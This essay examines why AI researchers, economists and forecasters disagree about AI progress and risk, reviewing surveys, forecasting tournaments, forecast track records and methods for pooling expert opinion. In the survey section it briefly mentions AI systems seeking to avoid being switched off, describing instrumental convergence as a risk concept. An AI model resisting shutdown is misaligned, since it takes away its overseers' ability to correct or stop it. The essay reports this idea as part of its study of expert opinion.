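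Frontier labs could shift opinion in AI similarly by hiring researchers who believe in building ever larger models and giving them the computing power to publish impressive results. Students would then learn those researchers' methods and perhaps their expectations too. However, a lab that hires people with mistaken ideas about how to improve AI will build worse models and lose customers. Unlike the drug company in the story, labs therefore have a reason to choose people who are right about the next model. This incentive does much less to correct mistaken beliefs about whether future AI will escape control, because a lab can sell excellent models for years before anyone finds out whether those beliefs are wrong.

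Selective hiring and private information can also reinforce each other. People who expected rapid progress in 2020 were more likely to join a lab, and what they saw there gave them good reason to think they had been right. An outsider who learns that lab staff expected rapid progress before they joined should give more weight to what they have seen since and less to how many of them agree, but she shouldn't ignore them.

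### Workplace culture and familiarity with the arguments

All the participants from frontier labs told Field and colleagues that they regularly discussed AI that improves itself. One said that leaders raised the subject and encouraged staff to think about it. A participant said that in universities, anyone who brought up an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another thought that most AI researchers never considered the question. Some of the disagreement may therefore arise because some researchers have barely formed a view.

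Commercial interests alone may not explain the confidence found in American labs. A professor in China said that Chinese AI companies concentrated on applications and making money, and that people found an intelligence explosion implausible or very distant. Like American labs, those companies have investors and unreleased models. If the professor was right, something specific to Silicon Valley must explain part of the gap. However, this is one person's impression from 2025, and Chinese companies may have changed since.

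Researchers also differ in how well they know the arguments about catastrophic risk. Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and received 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. He asked how well they knew various concepts, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as avoiding being switched off. The share who had never heard of it or knew only the name was 63% among all respondents and 70% among academics. (The abstract's figure of only 21% having heard of it does not fit these answers.) A third of respondents were unfamiliar even with the problem of aligning AI with human wishes.

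Field also asked how strongly people agreed with nine statements, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement.

| Statement (shortened) | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
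| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

In the survey, academics and industry staff gave similar answers, and both differed sharply from the safety researchers. On these questions, respondents' speciality predicted their views much better than whether they worked for a company or a university. But the survey included no more than about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, and probably few of the industry respondents came from frontier labs.

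The people who worried least were also the least familiar with the safety concepts. Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better, which assumes that knowing the arguments makes people worry. But lack of worry may instead explain the unfamiliarity, since someone who finds the danger far-fetched has little reason to read about it. Researchers can also understand the problem without knowing the jargon. Someone who has never heard the term "instrumental convergence" can still see why an AI system might resist being turned off, and 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

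### Incentives

Most lab researchers probably believe what they say about the path to automated research, even if their shares and careers influenced their views. Field and colleagues promised anonymity to the people they interviewed, and lab researchers still disagreed with academics. If lab staff had exaggerated only to please investors, they should have sounded more like academics in these interviews. Academics have incentives too. One lab researcher said people at universities feared losing funding if they discussed such ideas.

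The mixed views of the four former lab researchers are consistent with an explanation based on incentives or culture, since both influences weaken after someone leaves. But people who doubt a lab's plans may be more likely to leave it, and some former employees keep their shares. Four people are too few to decide between these possibilities.

Private information and selective hiring have the best support of the four explanations. METR has confirmed that labs hold relevant evidence that academics can't see, and lab staff say that believers tend to join. Culture and incentives probably contribute too. No existing study shows how much of the gap each of the four causes.

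### Are the people closest to AI less certain?

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie offered a different account of how distance from the work affects people's opinions. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, he described what he called the certainty trough, in which uncertainty falls and then rises again as distance from the work increases. The engineers who measured the missiles' accuracy knew how many assumptions went into the figures, so they were fairly uncertain about them. Managers and officers who supported the missiles but relied on other people's measurements were much more confident. Outsiders who distrusted the whole programme, or preferred bombers, were very uncertain.

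O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers had a wide range of worries about AI. Citing MacKenzie, they conclude that uncertainty is greatest among the researchers closest to the technology, but they report no measure of how certain people were or how close each was to developing AI. Researchers' opinions can vary without any of them being uncertain. For example, one may be sure that fraud is the main danger while another is sure that it is unemployment.

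In the interviews, by contrast, the researchers closest to the most capable models were the most confident that the path to automated research was clear. This is evidence against MacKenzie only if they also had direct knowledge of how much AI speeds up research. Someone who trains models at a lab may never have measured that effect across the lab's research as a whole. On that question she resembles MacKenzie's officers, because she is committed to the programme and relies on colleagues' figures.

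The people who measured the acceleration were much less certain. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Anthropic's own report also sounded more certain in public than in private, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts the two versions. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it put the central estimate just under 2 and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

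More of the uncertainty was lost as the result spread. METR's estimate applied to well-defined tasks and ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This single case fits MacKenzie's account well, but to test the account properly, researchers would have to ask people more and less closely involved in the work for a best guess and a range of plausible values, and see whose ranges were widest.

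### Agreeing about AI but not about its effects

People who seem to disagree about how capable AI will become may instead disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two disagreements. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents estimated the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the American economy both overall and under each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks.

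The groups largely agreed about AI itself. On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14% probability, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. The middle half of economists' answers ranged from about 7% to 20%. The study mostly treats AI company staff and policy researchers as one group of "AI experts", and the middle half of their answers ranged from 5% to 20%.

The economists and AI experts agreed less about the consequences of AI progress. If progress was rapid, the median economist expected the economy to grow by 3.5% a year around 2050, while the median AI expert expected 5.3%. AI experts also forecast 8% unemployment in that case, against the economists' 6%. Economists who expected modest effects often pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

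Karger and colleagues also measured where the economists disagreed. They collected low, middle and high estimates, which show each person's uncertainty as well as the differences between people. They then divided the total variance of the forecasts into four parts.

| Source of variance in economists' forecasts | GDP growth, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the economy within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
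| Disagreement between people about the economy within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between people about the scenarios | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For both outcomes, the economists disagreed far more about what a given level of AI would do than about which level to expect. This is evidence against the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that the main disagreement was about AI rather than economics.

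The disagreement about AI counts for so little partly because the economists expected even rapid progress to change growth only slightly. If rapid progress has a probability of *p* and raises annual growth by *d* percentage points compared with the other scenarios, the variance between scenarios is:

Variance between scenarios = *p*(1 − *p*)*d*²

With *p* at 14% and *d* at about 1 point, the variance between scenarios is about 0.12, or roughly 5% of the total variance of 2.23. If economists expected rapid progress to add 10 points instead, and nothing else changed, the variance between scenarios would be about 12, or around 85% of the total. Their disagreements about AI would then matter a great deal. The probabilities they gave for slow progress varied widely, with the middle half ranging from about 17% to 60%.

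The scenarios were also broad, combining progress in research, writing and robotics, so two people who both imagined rapid progress may have had different AI systems in mind. Some apparent disagreement about the economy may therefore be disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because the written explanations suggested that most people imagined similar systems. They also acknowledge that the survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to past experience. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The AI experts were too few to represent their professions.

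Even so, the study helps to explain why some disagreements between lab leaders and economists seem so hard to resolve. In 2025 Dario Amodei suggested that AI could push American unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The median economist forecast 6% for 2030, even when told to assume that AI had surpassed people at most tasks. Convincing economists that Amodei is right about the technology would therefore not convince them that he is right about jobs.

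## Whose forecasts of AI progress have been accurate

Nobody can check the economists' forecasts for 2050 yet, but the dates of many other AI forecasts have passed. Most of those forecasts underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve. Some well-known ones were wrong in the other direction, especially about how soon AI would replace skilled workers or speed them up.

### How to score a forecast

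Forecasters usually measure accuracy on yes-or-no questions with the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely confident mistake scores 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In 2022, for example, a group of superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, as early as it did. A group of experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. If we treat this as a yes-or-no question, the scores are:

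Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95

Experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84

The superforecasters and the experts both scored far worse than someone who tossed a coin. If AI had failed, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007, both excellent. A single result can't show that the superforecasters' 2.3% was an unreasonable forecast. Events with that probability happen about once in 43 times, so judging forecasters fairly requires many questions.

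The Brier score also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* but reports *p* should expect to score:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so she should expect to do worse if she exaggerates. People who give interviews have no such incentive to report exactly what they believe.

Forecasts can be scored only on questions that are specific, have a deadline and lead to an outcome anyone can verify. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) warns that real situations are much messier. Many public statements about AI don't meet these conditions. For example, Jacob Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. He gave a date but no probability, so he will not have been wrong if everyone is alive in 2030.

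Anthropic was more precise in March 2025, when it told the American government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the passage, which says such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. People could still argue for years about whether a model that proves theorems also matches a prize-winning biologist. One way to avoid this is to name a judge. In the 2022 tournament described below, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

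### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held this tournament from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and most of the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other threats. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online, with superforecasters and experts in separate groups. Each superforecaster group then merged with an expert group, debated again and submitted new forecasts.

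The organisers could not reward correct forecasts about 2100 in 2022, so they promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. They also paid bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

The experts and superforecasters began far apart and did not converge. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a few years, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. They disagreed most about AI. The median AI specialist gave about a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

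Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. Perfectly rational people who shared all their evidence would have moved closer together. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence for what they already thought, and did so more freely on distant questions, where no result would embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-term forecasts but not short-term ones. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were, much as language researchers misjudged their colleagues' views on scaling.

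The format may explain some of the stubbornness. One participant wrote under the announcement that feedback usually took more than a week, that others' notes were hasty and hard to follow, and that teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads were adequate for such complex topics. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who took part were also not a typical sample, since 42% of them, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common. The failure to agree therefore shows that these people could not persuade each other in writing over one summer and autumn. A longer or livelier exchange might have brought them closer.

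The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group of forecasters had assigned to four AI results. By 2025 the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
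| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts clearly did better than the superforecasters, but these averages make both groups' forecasts look worse than they were. The figures seem to be the average probability each group gave to a result at least as good as the one that occurred. Even an ideal forecaster would average about 50%, because half of all results should be better than her median forecast and half worse. By that standard, the experts were too cautious and the superforecasters much more so.

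The experts' advantage disappeared when the Institute looked at all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. One reason is that climate experts were less accurate than superforecasters about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and climate experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts overestimated it by more. Specialists in both AI and climate expected faster progress in their own field than the generalists did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate.

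Neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules do well. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of the participants' forecasts scored about one standard deviation better than the typical individual.

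The organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose views on long-range risk to trust, but the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the various risks were all close to zero. With so few results, many of them unrelated to AI, the tournament could have missed a modest relationship. But it gives an outsider no reason to think that better short-range forecasters are more or less worried about extinction than the others.

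### Earlier contests and surveys

Superforecasters had already underestimated AI before the tournament began. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of several benchmark scores for the following summer. The best score on MATH reached 50.3%, which the forecasters had considered very unlikely. For *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he entered his own forecasts for the next year alongside other people's. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, his forecasts and those of the public forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated, meaning their probabilities came closest to matching how often things happened. The superforecasters he had hired underestimated progress the most.

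Researchers have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Six years after the 2016 AI Impacts survey asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts "just right" overall. A later group did worse on a milestone that was much closer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* recounts that in mid-2022, researchers thought AI was still years away from writing a high school history essay. By Christmas that year, students were using ChatGPT to do their homework.

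### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters who expected rapid AI progress predicted 2025 benchmark results fairly well. AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, asked its followers for forecasts around the end of 2024 and received 421 responses. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results.

| Question about the end of 2025 | When people answered | Median forecast | Result |
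|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
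| Americans who named technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Some respondents had an advantage on FrontierMath that the table doesn't show. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* explains that people who had answered before the announcement gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that was already below this score. Late responses therefore contributed a good deal to the accuracy of the final median.

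The respondents were unrepresentative of AI practitioners, since most had worked in AI for five years or less and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Yet even they expected only about half of the revenue that the companies reached. The survey had given them an old starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the true figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, would have given $19 billion, still far too low. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so the year's results did little to settle which group was right.

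The experts on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, have forecast slower progress. Near the end of 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost as soon as the survey closed. The jump was smaller than it sounds, because this version of the test had only 15 problems. A reader pointed out that earlier models had together solved three of them, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

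The panel's forecasts of how long a software task AI could handle aged just as quickly. In April and May 2026, experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours at an 80% success rate, while superforecasters said 3.5 hours and the public said 3. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

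The panel has also forecast when AI would outdo the superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Institute's test of forecasting. The superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' 2030 and the public's 2033. By July 2026 several models had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The forecasts could still prove right, because they were about when AI would beat the superforecasters rather than match them. Good Judgment had already argued, in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, that such a win would mean less than it seemed, because the human scores date from 2024 and many questions concern weather, sport or financial data. Good Judgment has an obvious interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but some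 of the superforecasters on the panel had made the same objections.

### Were company leaders right?

The most favourable comparison for the companies comes from the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, who also sits on LEAP, reviewed 18 months of forecasts. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts had done better but still underestimated it. He found that, for the most part, only company leaders had been too optimistic, and only slightly. In his view, an outsider who expected what company leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

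In one of Todd's examples, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Todd also includes one of his own forecasts that was too low. He predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's predictions, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

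Other assessments of past forecasts are harsher on AI company leaders. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September and counted only one as correct, the prediction that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The misses included Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

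Todd and the Ledger may both be right, because the Ledger counts near misses as misses, while Todd allows for delays. Which is more useful depends on the decision. A forecast that comes true a year late can still be useful to a student choosing a career, but it may ruin an investor who borrowed money because of it. Company leaders also make most of their predictions in speeches and interviews, without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them to compare with the panel's. Some of their boldest predictions are also unresolved. In January 2025, Amodei told an audience in Davos that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasted this prediction with the average expert's view.

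Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made far more detailed predictions. In April 2025 he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and soon surpasses people at everything. Critics called it wildly aggressive. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), his team estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Todd cites a later estimate of 70–90%. These are the forecasters' own estimates, but they also published a list of every quantitative prediction and its result. The scenario has been surprisingly close for one that many readers took for science fiction, though so far only its early and least dramatic part can be checked.

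### The mathematics forecasts

Forecasters seem to have made their largest recent error about mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences when AI would solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2024. The researchers' median answer, according to Todd, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, the median forecast, made less than two years earlier, was about 28 years too late.

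LEAP's panel did only slightly better. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) summarises the experts' written reasons, which help to explain the error. Many who gave low probabilities thought that such problems needed deep new concepts, which language models could not produce. One pointed out that a gifted student can solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Those who gave high probabilities replied that mathematics was unusually suitable for AI because a computer can check a proof.

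However, some low forecasts reflected the prize's rules rather than doubts about AI's mathematical ability. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and several panellists thought this made 2027 almost impossible whatever AI achieved.

One prominent forecast was accurate. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later revealed to be Navier–Stokes, and that it might take a year or a year and a half. A solution appeared about 20 months after he spoke, although it came from a rival company. Experts who gave high probabilities often cited Hassabis, while those who gave low ones mostly ignored him or dismissed corporate announcements in general. The usual suspicion of people with something to sell misled the second group, because Hassabis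 knew about work that they couldn't see.

Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who in July 2025 predicted rapid progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". But *2025 in AI predictions* marks as correct Marcus's own prediction that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the hard tasks he had listed for a bet with the researcher Miles Brundage. It also includes a failed forecast that was too optimistic about AI progress, by Aidan McLau, who posts about AI under that name and gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem during 2025.

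McLau's forecast has a Brier score of 0.6², or 0.36, while anyone who had said 2% would have scored 0.0004, which is much better. But McLau expected the breakthrough only nine months too early, while the median researcher expected it 28 years too late. A score on one deadline doesn't reflect this difference, so a person's record can look very different depending on which deadlines the questions used.

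### When experts expected too much

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Five years later hospitals were still short of radiologists, and the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more of them in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had been thinking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

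This defence is partly fair. But Hinton's advice was about training doctors, and whether to train them depended on the whole job, not just reading images. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, choose which scans to do and take legal responsibility for the result. Hinton knew as much as anyone about the networks that would read the images, but he had no special knowledge of hospitals. A young doctor who followed his advice would have missed out on a good career.

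Experts made a similar mistake about how AI tools would affect programmers' speed. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, who did 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI tools. Machine-learning experts predicted that the tools would cut the time needed by 38%, and economists predicted 39%. The developers expected to save 24%. Instead, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

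They didn't notice, and after the trial they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. This is a reason to be cautious about practitioners' impressions of how useful AI is, even in their own work. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff estimated that AI had doubled their coding speed. The staff may have been right, since they had better tools, but people who enjoy using a tool can evidently misjudge it by a wide margin.

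METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial seemed to finish about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but the uncertainty range for each estimate included no gain. The true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and withheld the tasks on which they expected it to help most. METR decided it had to change the design as a result. The experts' forecast of a 38% time saving was badly wrong for the tools of early 2025, but may have been roughly right for those of a year or two later.

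Hinton and the people who forecast the trial's result expected AI to change a particular job sooner than it did. The researchers who said 2054 underestimated what AI would be able to do. Customers also paid for AI much sooner than nearly everyone predicted, and presumably found it useful, so it would be wrong to conclude that experts expect too little of AI in tests and too much of it at work.

### Why a good record may not carry over

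The recent forecasts all cover the same period of unusually fast progress. When AI improves quickly, it does so in mathematics, programming and computer use at once, so someone who always guesses high will be right repeatedly for the same reason. The formula for the effective number of experts also applies to questions. If a forecaster's errors on 20 benchmarks have a correlation of 0.3, those 20 results provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones. If progress had stalled in 2023, the superforecasters would now look right, and Kokotajlo would be one of many people who predicted advances too early. The researchers surveyed in 2016 have a record that also covers slower years, but it is a record of the whole group, and most of its members never made another public forecast.

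Famous predictions are also a biased sample, because people remember the triumphs and the disasters. Suppose 1,000 commentators each make three bold predictions, and each prediction has a one-in-ten chance of coming true by luck. On average, one commentator will get all three right, and editors will credit her with foresight. Hinton's remark about radiologists became famous because it was wrong. An outsider can't learn from either kind of example how often such people are right. That requires recording all of a person's forecasts before the results are known, as tournaments and panels do.

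Skill at forecasting test scores may also not help with forecasting politics or public opinion. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that correctly described chatbots, models that reason in written notes, and AI agents. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) found that most of its technical claims held up, but most of its claims about politics and culture did not. Kokotajlo had expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps. Similarly, in the *AI 2027* scenario China brings its AI companies under central control by mid-2026, but the companies still compete with one another. Forecasters can extrapolate benchmark scores from past trends, but they have no comparable trend for what a government will do. The AI Digest respondents made a smaller error of the same kind when they overestimated how much Americans would worry about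 technology.

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts, made by very large crowds, generally matched how often events occurred, but they contained systematic errors in some of the most consequential areas.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe have no track record yet, and each year without a catastrophe adds almost no evidence about whose forecasts are better. Suppose the AI specialists' 3% chance of extinction and the superforecasters' 0.38% are spread evenly over the years from 2022 to 2100. The specialists would then have given about a 99.85% chance that humanity would survive AI until the end of 2026, and the superforecasters about 99.98%. These probabilities are so close that four years of survival should hardly change anyone's mind about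 which group is right, and forty more would not change it by much.

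## How to combine the opinions of experts who disagree

An outsider who has gathered forecasts from many experts still has to turn them into a single answer. Suppose she wants to know how likely AI is to carry out whole research projects without human help by 2030. She asks 40 lab researchers, who all say 60%, and 400 academics, who all say 20%. (These figures are invented, and the agreement within each group is simplified.) She can defend almost any answer between 20% and 60%, depending on how she combines the forecasts.

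### Averages, medians and log-odds

The simplest method is a weighted average. If *p* is each expert's probability and *w* is her share of the weight, with the shares adding up to 1, then:

Pooled probability = Σ*wp*

Weighting all 440 people equally gives about 24%, while weighting the two groups equally gives 40%. The first method assumes that all the experts are equally accurate and that their mistakes are unrelated, and the second assumes that having ten times as many academics adds nothing. But with equal weights per person, an outsider doesn't have to judge the experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites studies in which equal weights did about as well as more elaborate ones, or only slightly worse.

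The median of the 440 answers is 20%, and it would still be 20% if every lab researcher said 99%. The median therefore protects against absurd answers, but it is a poor way to learn from a well-informed minority. It is most useful for quantities without an upper limit, such as dates. If one person in a survey of 100 says a milestone is 10,000 years away, the average moves by about a century and the median barely moves.

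Some forecasters average log-odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 60% means odds of 1.5 and 20% means odds of 0.25. The formula is:

ln(pooled odds) = Σ*w* ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Averaging log-odds changes little in the example, giving 23% with equal weights per person and 38% with equal weights per group. It matters far more when some experts give tiny probabilities. If one group says 20% and an equally weighted group says 0.12%, the simple average is about 10% and the log-odds average is 1.7%. Changing one answer from 0.1% to 0.01% barely affects a simple average, but in log-odds that change is about as large as going from 10% to 1%. A single answer of 0% would make the log-odds average 0%, whatever the other experts said.

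Ville Satopää and colleagues tested a version of this method in 2014 on 69 questions about world politics, with forecasts from more than 1,300 people. They averaged the log-odds and then moved the result further from 50%, which beat several common methods. This adjustment makes sense when each forecaster has only part of the evidence. Suppose two people start at 50% and each reaches 70% from different evidence. Someone with both sets of evidence would be at about 84%. But if both people relied on the same evidence, the right answer is still 70%, so it would be a mistake to adjust the average forecast of 40 colleagues who had all seen the same internal test.

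### Cooke's performance weighting

In the 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke began to develop a method that weights experts by how well they do on a test. Hanea and Nane call it the best-known method of its kind in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. The experts first answer seed questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. For each quantity they give a low, a middle and a high value, which they should think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively.

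These values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Let *p* be those expected shares, *s* the shares the expert actually achieved, and *q* the number of seed questions. Then:

Calibration score = probability that χ² ≥ 2*q*Σ*s* ln(*s*/*p*)

Here χ² is a standard statistical distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. With 20 questions, the ideal result is 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in the four ranges. An expert who gets 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores 0.62. An expert who gets 3, 7, 6 and 4 scores 0.026, because seven true answers fell in the first and last ranges instead of two.

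The expert also gets an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Her weight is the product of her calibration and information scores, and *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) explains that anyone who performs too poorly gets a weight of zero. Experts can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges. Even if the overconfident expert's information score were twice the other's, the better-calibrated expert would receive 92% of the weight.

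In the running example, the outsider could ask both groups 20 questions about, say, next year's test scores and electricity use. If the lab researchers as a group scored 0.62 and the academics 0.026, with equal information scores, the pooled answer would be about 58%. If the scores were reversed, it would be 22%.

Most experts do badly on such tests. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, reviewed 33 applications of the method and found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Outsiders also can't identify the accurate experts by reputation. Cooke wrote in the magazine *Resources* that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status.

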